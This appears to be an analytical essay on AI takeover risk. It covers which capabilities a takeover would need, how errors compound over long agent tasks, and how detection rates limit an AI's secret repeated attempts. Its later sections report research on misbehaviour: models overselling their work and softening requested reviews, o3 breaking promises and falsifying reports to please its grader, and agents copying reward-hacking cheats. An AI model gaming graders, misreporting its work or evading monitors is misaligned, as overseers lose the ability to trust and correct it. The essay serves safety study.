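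Most of these conversions need something besides the outstanding ability, such as ordinary social skills or basic business sense. They therefore make an "all of these" list easier to satisfy without turning it into a list where any one ability is enough. They also take time. If the invented AI could use its research skill to raise every other ability to 70 within a year, its wait under the "all of these" rule would fall from five years to one. But it would have to avoid being stopped during that year, and it might still lack the abilities it needed to do that.

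Bostrom also thought that a "wise singleton", a mind that is patient, careful about existential risks and free of opponents, could eventually take over much of the reachable universe with only a few narrow strengths. An AI trying to take power from people has many opponents, so his claim isn't strong support for a disjunctive rule, and we can't infer from it which abilities the AI would need to overcome those opponents.

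The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether a large gain in intelligence has to bring a similar gain in power. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he noted that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterward, without any comparable effect. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence facing humanity to a human facing a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant facing a mouse. Carlsmith, who is more worried about AI than Davis, similarly points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. If Davis is right, even an AI with very high scores on every list might not have the power to take over.

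### Help from people and other software

The lists describe what AI systems can do, but an ability they lack can come from somewhere else. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares this to a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which some harmful outcome becomes feasible. A government, a laboratory or a criminal group already has some of the rungs, such as money, expertise, materials or a trusted audience, and AI adds some of the missing ones. The same model might therefore make the outcome feasible for one group and leave another far short of it.

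People could supply two of Carlsmith's three properties. If a system were superb at hacking and persuasion but had no objectives and no understanding of power, an intelligence agency could choose its targets, decide when to hide and when to act, and step in whenever the work needed strategic judgment. If this arrangement went far enough, it could permanently disempower almost everyone. It could also happen sooner than a takeover by an AI with all three properties, because the AI would need only one of them.

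A takeover in this case still requires all three abilities, but the agency and its AI have them together, so the AI doesn't need to have them all itself. It also wouldn't be an AI takeover in the strict sense, since people would end up in control. The arrangement has weaknesses too, because the staff have to keep exchanging messages with their systems, which an investigator might notice, and they can direct only so many systems at once.

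Still, a coup by people using AI has a lot in common with a takeover by AI itself. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it for political strategy, propaganda and finding weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. In one example, a company's chief executive uses AI skilled at research and hacking to give other systems secret loyalties. A forum post titled *AI-enabled coups* argues that these scenarios largely carry over to AI takeover. A misaligned AI with those skills might be able to make other systems secretly loyal to itself.

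Outside help could also shorten the wait for the invented AI. If it could get people to do all its physical work, the wait under the "all of these" rule would fall from five years to three, and persuasion would become the limiting ability. But an AI that is bad at persuasion might struggle to recruit those people, so assessors can't treat every ability that someone else could provide as unnecessary.

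Other software can also fill gaps in a model's abilities. A model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator. Carlsmith allows that a planning system could consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans on its own. Safety assessors who test each model separately could miss an ability that appears only when several systems work together.

### Limits that cover one ability at a time

Some AI companies have set thresholds for individual dangerous abilities in their safety policies. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organization Apollo Research argue that these thresholds are unlikely to reflect the danger of abilities in combination. Thresholds don't usually account for what happens when a model has different abilities at different levels.

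If a company sets a limit of 70 for hacking and 70 for persuasion, a model that scores 68 on both is within the limits, while one that scores 75 on hacking and 10 on persuasion is not. The first model may still be more dangerous if the two abilities are much more useful together than apart. Separate limits work only if each is low enough to allow for everything else the model can do. Bengio and colleagues warn that abilities may interact in ways researchers don't yet understand well, which makes it hard to tell when a model has become dangerous.

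Stix and colleagues also found no consensus on which abilities matter, what smaller abilities they consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. For example, many experts regard an AI's ability to sustain and spread itself as a risk, but they disagree about whether this strictly requires the ability to copy itself. Companies also measure the same thing differently. In 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's threshold depended on whether people had used the AI to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. A model could plausibly meet one threshold without meeting the other.

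Because of this uncertainty, Stix and colleagues recommend that governments and companies also restrict where they use AI, what tools it can access and what it has permission to do. Even a very persuasive AI can't persuade anyone by email if it can't send email. Such restrictions work under either rule and don't require anyone to agree on a list first. But they make AI less useful, so Stix and colleagues expect growing pressure to relax them. They also warn that more advanced systems might talk people into granting extra access or find a way around the restrictions.

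### What evidence would help

More detailed takeover scenarios would help show which abilities a takeover would need. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. With a detailed scenario, researchers can ask which ability each step depends on and whether another ability could replace it. An AI's weakness in one area would be reassuring if many different scenarios needed that ability, but much less so if the scenarios had little in common. The Existential Risk Observatory announced in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* that it was working on research of this kind with two other organizations.

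Researchers can also test whether a gain in one ability gets people or AIs through a whole chain of tasks. In biology, writing better plans apparently wasn't enough. According to CSIS, nonexperts who used a leading AI model in one study had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial of laboratory work with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed several stages.

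The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence in the other direction, because OpenAI's models carried out much of a real attack on their own, and everything they needed was online. Some routes to power may therefore have few requirements that AI doesn't already meet, while others have many, so researchers may have to assess each route separately.

Better measurements would help with any rule. In April 2026, TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* used a forecasting test to represent political strategy, although forecasting is at best a small part of what a politician does. It had no test for deception, one of the nine abilities the site's makers started from. Its latest scores for persuasion and for an AI's ability to spread copies of itself were 13 months old.

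A more direct approach would be to give AI agents a long, harmless project in a simulated company and have human experts help them with different abilities, separately and in combination. If help with planning alone took the agents from failure to success, weak planning would have been holding them back. If no single kind of help made much difference but two together did, the project would require both abilities, which separate tests of each would miss. If the agents succeeded even when the researchers took away the tools for their best skill, they would have found a way to complete the project without relying on that skill.

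## How errors add up over a long plan

An AI with every ability a takeover requires could still fail by making an ordinary mistake partway through. If any failed step ruins the whole plan, an agent that fails one step in a hundred has a 90% chance of finishing ten steps but only a 0.004% chance of finishing a thousand. Whether this protects people depends on how an agent's error rate changes over a long task and on how many of its mistakes it can undo.

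### The half-life model

Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. Ord asked why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour one, which might seem to be just two eight-hour tasks in a row. His proposed answer is that the agent's chance of making a fatal error in the next unit of work, given that it hasn't made one yet, stays roughly constant throughout a task. This chance is called the hazard rate, and it is also constant for a radioactive atom, which is equally likely to decay in any given minute.

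Suppose an agent has a chance q of getting through an hour of work, measured by how long the work takes a skilled person. Its chance of getting through t hours in a row is then q^t. The 50% time horizon, H, is the length at which this chance equals one half, so q^H = 1/2 and q = 2^(−1/H). The chance of success on a task of length t is therefore:

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

H is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

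*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) put the highest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours. By Ord's formula, such a model has a 2.5% chance of a fatal error in each hour of work. The longest task it can complete with probability p is H × log₂(1/p), where H is the time horizon, or about 8.7 hours for 80% and 23 minutes for 99%. A task of 1,000 hours, roughly six months of full-time work, is 37 half-lives long, so the model would complete it in about 7 of every trillion attempts.

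These figures are illustrations from software tasks, not estimates of takeover risk. Nobody knows how many hours of work a takeover would involve, and much of that work would be nothing like programming.

Ord's formula fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes. That is about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He inferred that long tasks probably consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them usually means failing the task, and that the agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

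People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their errors. He also pointed out that the graph combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

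### The correction

Ord changed his mind in February 2026 after seeing a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had used a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that allows the hazard rate to change as a task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is:

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 × (t/H)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life formula again. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord was convinced that the rate falls because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as the simpler version.

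Ord gives k as about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton's values for leading models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. This difference greatly affects predictions for long tasks. The table shows what the formula implies for an agent with a 27-hour horizon.

| Value of k | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 1,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
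| 1 (constant hazard) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 7 in a trillion |
| 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 17 in a billion |
| 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 0.235% |
| 0.37 (the human value) | 1.3 hours | 1 second | 7% |

Lowering k from 1 to 0.6 makes success on the 1,000-hour task more than 300 million times as likely. It also makes the agent less reliable on short tasks, because every version of the curve passes through 50% at 27 hours. An AI with a low k would be better suited to an ambitious project that can survive some mistakes, but worse suited to a job made up of small steps that all have to go right. The one-second figure should not be taken literally, since it lies far outside the range METR has measured.

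Predictions for very long tasks also depend on the choice of curve. METR's usual curve, which falls more slowly for such tasks, fitted slightly better than Hamilton's Weibull curve. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Both curves can match that ratio exactly, with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours. But for a 1,000-hour task, METR's curve then predicts a success rate of 4.3%, while the Weibull curve predicts 0.015%. The two curves also disagree about very short tasks, which is why Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

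The 27-hour figure is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's earlier results depend on its estimates of how long tasks take people. A systematic error in those estimates as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If the 27-hour figure were off by that much, the predicted success rate on a 1,000-hour task with k at 0.6 could be anywhere from about 0.005% to 2.5%.

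There are also few long tasks to learn from. When METR (2026) expanded its collection in January, it doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only to 31 out of 228. Any prediction about 1,000 hours extends the curve far beyond the data.

### Does an agent get safer as it goes?

Zhao shows that the falling hazard rate in Hamilton's curve can't establish that an agent that has survived the first day of a project is less likely to fail on the second. This is because METR compares different tasks and never observes the same task at several lengths.

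Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard, and that its hazard rate is constant within each task. If its half-life is 100 hours on the easy tasks and 10 hours on the hard ones, it will succeed at 72% of ten-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, a constant hazard rate would then imply a success rate of about 4% at 100 hours. The actual rate would be 25%, because the agent still completes half of the easy tasks. The hazard rate estimated from the overall results would therefore fall as tasks get longer, even though it stays constant within each task.

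Zhao proposes using repeated attempts to distinguish these explanations. If the hazard rate within a task is constant, succeeding twice at a five-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at an otherwise similar ten-hour task. This remains true on average when some tasks are harder than others, provided that difficulty varies in the same way at every length. A single task that is as hard as the two successes will be more than twice as long if the hazard rate falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

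In METR's public data, Zhao found no model whose results clearly pointed to a falling hazard rate. Results for five leading models in an older version of the data pointed to a rising rate. In the newer version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that compared the 50% horizon for one success with the 50% horizon for four successes in a row. A constant hazard rate would make the second horizon four times shorter, but it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

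This doesn't prove that agents get worse as they work. The test relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and Zhao notes that the same results could appear if human time is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for AI. There is evidence that it sometimes is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that METR tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than those that take two minutes. An agent with a constant hazard rate that succeeded at 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed at only about 21% of 30-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between length and difficulty will stay the same for tasks longer than the current ones.

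Experiments that control a task's length come closer to answering the question, but their results conflict. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers more than 10,000 runs by nine models on artificial tasks of varying length. A constant chance of failure at each step best described the results in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success fell differently, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length and then failing. The paper compared the constant-chance pattern only with a sudden drop and a straight-line decline in success, so it could not have identified a chance of failure that falls gradually over the course of a task.

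*Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes that reliability declines faster than a constant error rate would predict. One of its ten models, Qwen3 30B, succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. With a constant error rate, it would have succeeded at 33% of tasks four times as long, but it managed only 22.2%. However, the average for all ten models fell more slowly than a constant error rate would predict, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones instead of about 34%.

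The share of runs that ended before completing the first subtask also rose with task length, from 1% to 25% for one model. Errors late in a task can't explain failures at its beginning, so the longer tasks were probably harder from the start.

This doesn't change the average success rate that METR observed on tasks of a given length, but it does affect what we should expect from an AI that has already begun a long plan. If long tasks sometimes succeed only because they are easy, a good start is partly a sign that the plan is easy, not that the AI has become more dependable.

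### Second chances

An agent that fails may be able to start again. If it has a 0.235% chance of completing a 1,000-hour task, as the Weibull curve predicts with k = 0.6, then 1,000 independent attempts give it about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A company's computers could run many of these attempts at once.

An AI that has to keep its attempts secret is much less likely to succeed. Suppose people discover one failure in ten and end the whole effort when they do. Each attempt then has a 0.235% chance of succeeding and roughly a 10% chance of failing and being discovered. Otherwise, the AI fails unnoticed and can try again. The effort ends in either success or discovery, so the overall chance of success is 0.235 / (0.235 + 9.98), or about 2.3%. Allowing more attempts hardly helps, because the AI can expect to be caught after about ten. If people discovered only one failure in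 a hundred, the overall chance would rise to about 19%.

In this example, doubling the AI's chance of succeeding on each attempt has almost the same effect as halving the chance that people notice a failure. Either change raises the AI's overall chance of success from 2.3% to about 4.5%. Better monitoring can therefore make up for some of the protection people lose as agents become more capable.

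The calculation probably overestimates the AI's chances, because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's attempts at a METR task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. In the most extreme case, a 0.235% success rate could mean that the AI always succeeds at one plan in 425 and always fails at the rest. Trying the same plan 1,000 times would then be no better than trying it once, although trying 1,000 different plans might still work.

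The AI would do better to repair mistakes before they ruin the plan. In the half-life model, catching nine out of ten otherwise fatal errors cuts the hazard rate to a tenth and makes every time horizon ten times longer. The 27-hour agent would then complete a 1,000-hour task 7.7% of the time instead of 7 times in a trillion. If it caught 99 out of 100, it would succeed 77% of the time. The agents that solved the million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle relied on this kind of correction, voting on each move before making it.

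In METR's tests, an error message or a program that won't run often shows agents that they have made a mistake, and the measured time horizons already include the benefit of fixing those mistakes. An AI trying to take power would get fewer such signals, so its success on software tasks could overstate how well it would carry out a secret plan, even if each step were no harder. It would also matter whether the remaining errors were random or systematic, because repeating a step can't remove an error that the AI makes every time.

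### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, who debated the limits of AI progress with Cotra, tried to measure reliability separately from ability. They borrowed four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures cause. They divided these into 12 measures.

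One measure of consistency scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. Succeeding four times out of five gets only 0.36. Other measures compare the agent's actions and costs between attempts, or check whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when wrong.

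The revised version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks from a collection called GAIA. These tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. The models also handled 26 airline customer-service cases from another collection, τ-bench. The researchers excluded 24 other τ-bench cases that contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made some of the tools fail.

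Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt, and larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but some were surprisingly sensitive to changes in wording.

Recent models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on the GAIA benchmark they had not become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. This would make errors harder to correct, because an agent that can't identify which parts of its work are wrong can't focus its checks on them.

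Safety results were more encouraging, as the newest models broke fewer rules and most violations did limited harm. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time can still cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, which an average could hide.

The study has important limits. It used only two collections of tasks, ran the agents in only one way on each, and relied on an AI to judge rule-breaking. Other researchers might reasonably combine the 12 measures differently. The agents also ran at settings that minimize randomness where the models allowed it, which may have made them look more reliable than they are in normal use.

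METR's data seem more favorable to AI. Forethought reports that in the original results, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, which fits METR's expectation of a similar trend at higher success rates. But growing at the same rate doesn't close the gap. By the half-life formula, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take almost two years to reach the 50% horizon's current length, or about three years with k at 0.6.

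The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. For example, one agent might always solve three out of ten tasks, always fail five, and solve the other two half the time. A better agent might always solve six, always fail two, and solve the remaining two half the time. Accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, but the consistency score is 0.8 for both. The better agent reliably solves some tasks that its predecessor couldn't, but it is erratic on different tasks at the edge of its ability.

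METR's trend is the more worrying of the two for takeover scenarios, because a plan at the edge of one model's ability may be routine for a later one. The consistency results are reassuring only as long as a takeover requires some steps that an AI can't yet do reliably.

Results from ordinary work suggest that METR's horizons may also overstate what AI can do on tasks outside its tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the longest tasks that each company's AI systems can complete for its own staff with 80% success. The estimates are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. For the same models, extrapolations based on METR's data gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

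Naam had no direct METR measurements for this comparison and had to infer them from Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. Critics have also suggested that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Even so, the direction of the gap is plausible. METR says that its agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

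### What measurement would settle the matter

Zhao calls for experiments that test agents on the same task at several lengths. Researchers could give agents a project that can be extended, such as maintaining a simulated company's accounts for one week, one month or six months. Each week would need to be equally difficult, and every agent would need to try each version many times. If the success rate fell by the same proportion with each added week, the hazard rate would be constant. If agents that got through the early weeks failed less often later, across many attempts at the same project, Ord's corrected view would be right about the agents themselves and not just about the mix of tasks.

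Researchers would need about 300 independent attempts without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time. METR usually runs six attempts per task. The tasks would also have to be almost flawless, because even a perfect agent would score only 98% if the scoring program was wrong on one task in 50.

Researchers should test recovery separately by planting errors partway through a project and recording how many the agent notices, how quickly it notices them, and whether it can repair the damage. Some errors should trigger an obvious warning, such as a program crash, while others should stay hidden, such as a supplier's lie about a delivery. If agents repaired the obvious errors but missed the hidden ones, their time horizons on software tasks would be weak evidence of how long they could keep a plan going among people who might deceive them.

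## Whether agents fail at random or in a consistent direction

Whether agents' errors share a direction matters because retrying a task or having several copies vote removes only random mistakes. It also affects what kind of danger to expect, since random mistakes look like accidents, while mistakes that keep pushing toward the same unwanted result look more like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Splitting error into two parts

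Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind is more common. The work came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, and one of the researchers was Sohl-Dickstein, whose 2023 theory predicts that smarter systems will behave less coherently. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split the error in its answers into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

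Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance / error

This ratio is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and four agents each answer it four times.

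| Agent | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 6, 8, 6, 8 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| D | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B and D have the same error-incoherence even though B's error is nine times as large, because the ratio measures the composition of an error, not its size.

If an agent passes a pass-or-fail software test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, is p. This is the chance that an agent that has just failed the test would pass it on another try. An agent that can never pass the test scores 0, which means its error is perfectly consistent, even if it is trying as hard as it can to do what people asked.

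The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The models answered multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science and general knowledge, worked on 500 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench collection, and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they felt about being disconnected. For the multiple-choice answers, the researchers used several versions of the formula that work with probabilities and got similar results with each. They ran the tests in the summer of 2025, so the results don't cover the much stronger models that companies released in 2026.

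### Longer work and less consistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer and, in software repair, rose with the number of actions the agent took. The pattern held for every leading model they tested, and they consider it their most robust finding. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected almost every time they asked it.

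Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. To check this, the researchers split each model's attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. Their mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but less consistent or about the same on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

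The researchers also ran a small experiment in which they knew exactly what goal the model was supposed to pursue. They used a standard method to move step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function in four dimensions. They then trained language models of different sizes, from 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to predict each next step. Each trained model then had to move toward the lowest point from 4,096 starting points, using its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

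Larger models ended up closer to the bottom, but their bias, or consistent error, shrank faster than their variance, or inconsistent error. Each model always took the same step from the same place, so the variance here is between starting points.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They gave the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They did not conclude that such AI would be safe, and they thought models might still consistently pursue a goal that developers trained into them by mistake. They therefore recommended more research on badly chosen training goals and on reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

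### Does the ratio measure what people fear?

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that "incoherence" in everyday English suggests a muddled mind that can't pursue anything, whereas the researchers had measured only how much of a model's error came from variance rather than bias. Their definition would make a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million almost completely incoherent, even though it would hardly ever fail, and would make a broken model that gave the same answer to every question perfectly coherent.

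One of the researchers replied that the term had confused people and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The team later revised the paper and the blog post about it, and the paper now calls the measure "error-incoherence".

Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the hastily written blog post but defended the paper. He thought people would be much better off if the rare errors of RobertM's nearly perfect model were inconsistent, because any unwanted goal it pursued would then differ between copies and change over time. That would make a conspiracy difficult, since the conspirators would have to keep pursuing the same goal.

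But the ratio is an average over all of a model's errors, most of which may be harmless. A model that made 1,000 careless mistakes and one deliberate attempt at sabotage would still have a very high ratio, because the sabotage, the only error that mattered, would barely affect the average.

RobertM also complained that the researchers had assumed away deceptive AI. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive AI fits their framework easily, because consistently causing an outcome people did not want counts as bias. That is right in principle, but Bostrom's scheming AI behaves well during testing. The researchers would have no error to classify until it stopped behaving well, and their exam questions and software repairs gave it little reason to stop.

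An AI can also vary its methods while pursuing one aim, as a burglar might try a different window each night to get into the same house. Its behavior can then look random if researchers record only the methods. To detect the consistent aim, they have to measure the outcome the AI is working toward. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure bias with any confidence when they don't know what that outcome is.

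RobertM has the better case on model size. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that greater intelligence went with greater incoherence in two of the three settings the paper highlights. The two are his own survey of scientists' opinions and the experiment with the bowl-shaped function. RobertM noted that the small models in that experiment were biased because they lacked the ability to reach the bottom, which is very different from having a different goal. The results for language models are mixed. With Google's Gemma 3, for instance, larger models were more coherent on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions.

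### Harder questions and different kinds of failure

Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that answers from long attempts may vary more because of how the questions work, whichever model is answering. It argues that for many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can support any of them.

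Another of the researchers' results supports this doubt. When they used a setting that makes models reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made mistakes more random, error-incoherence should have risen. More likely, models reason for longer when they are already uncertain, and uncertain models give varied answers. The link between longer reasoning and incoherence is still useful for predicting how models fail on long tasks, but it gives little reason to think that shorter reasoning would make them more consistent.

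*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure mixes failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for information that would have shown the danger, or have everything it needs and still choose badly. The post proposes testing for the first by repeating the instruction just before the decision, and for the second by offering the agent a way to ask for more information. If neither change fixes the behavior, the problem would be the agent's values.

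The post predicts that forgetting causes most of the measured incoherence, but it reports no results. The real incidents of 2025 and 2026 suggest that other causes matter too. PocketOS's agent never checked its guess about what it was deleting. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant facts but dismissed them when it published a harmful software package. Neither proposed remedy would clearly have helped in that case, but that doesn't prove that the model's values were at fault, because it may have judged the evidence badly.

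These causes also don't correspond one-to-one with bias and variance. An agent that never checks before deleting things will repeat the same mistake, which counts as bias even though the agent has no unwanted goal. Consistent errors are therefore weak evidence of an unwanted goal unless they share a feature that such a goal would explain.

### Mistakes that make the work look better

Hägele and colleagues believed their tasks rewarded what people actually wanted. They warned that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models improve, because every other source shrinks. Critics and defenders of the paper can agree on this, and several studies from 2026 suggest it is already happening.

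One form of consistent failure is apparent-success-seeking, Greenblatt's term for the overselling and corner-cutting he saw in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These errors mostly made the models' work look better than it was. If they were random, the models should have undersold their work about as often as they oversold it. The models' reports listed everything they had finished but played down what they had left out. When a model arranged for another AI to review its work, it sometimes worded the request so that the review would be gentler.

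In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt suspects this comes from a jumble of drives and rules of thumb that did well in training, rather than from a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage. They probably did well because graders rewarded work that looked complete when they couldn't easily tell whether it was. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, often declared a job finished just before it ran out of room for more text. Greenblatt suggests it may have learned in training that going over the limit was risky.

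His evidence is mainly one researcher's experience, although others had told him similar things. He also gives models unusually long and difficult tasks, which he thinks makes the problem more common and easier to see. His account shows that errors can share a direction, but not how often they do.

### Siding with the grader

In July, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a more controlled study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested whether models do what their developers want or what the models think the grader will reward. These usually coincide, so to tell which one a model was following, the researchers had to make it believe that the two conflicted.

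They did this by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the leadership's. Stating the preferences in the instructions would not have worked as well, because models sometimes recognize such a conflict as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want.

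The researchers applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's model o3. The run used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from graded tasks, and included no safety training. As the run progressed, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws. Its preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

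The next experiments tested more serious behavior than coding style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the work without that tool. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a copy from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

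These errors have a clear direction, and Hägele's method could easily miss it. A model that follows the grader makes no errors when the grader rewards the right answer, so the direction shows only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and did not test the product OpenAI sells. But they found a similar effect in a different model, gpt-oss-120b. Redwood Research had trained a version of that model in a way that led it to cheat on software tests. Changing what this version believed about the grader's taste in code shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

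### Cheating that spreads

An agent can also learn to fail in a consistent direction from the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks and told agents to say so if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% still cheated by writing code that passed the faulty test.

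Vaid then placed agents in teams that could see one another's earlier work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of the rise from 7% to 94% came from the team instructions, which included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents read that sentence, 44% of them cheated. In an experiment that varied how many accepted cheats agents saw, a single one raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

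An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat shows other agents a method that works and that they take the "accepted" label as permission, so rejection removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had accepted anything. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning and two did after a second.

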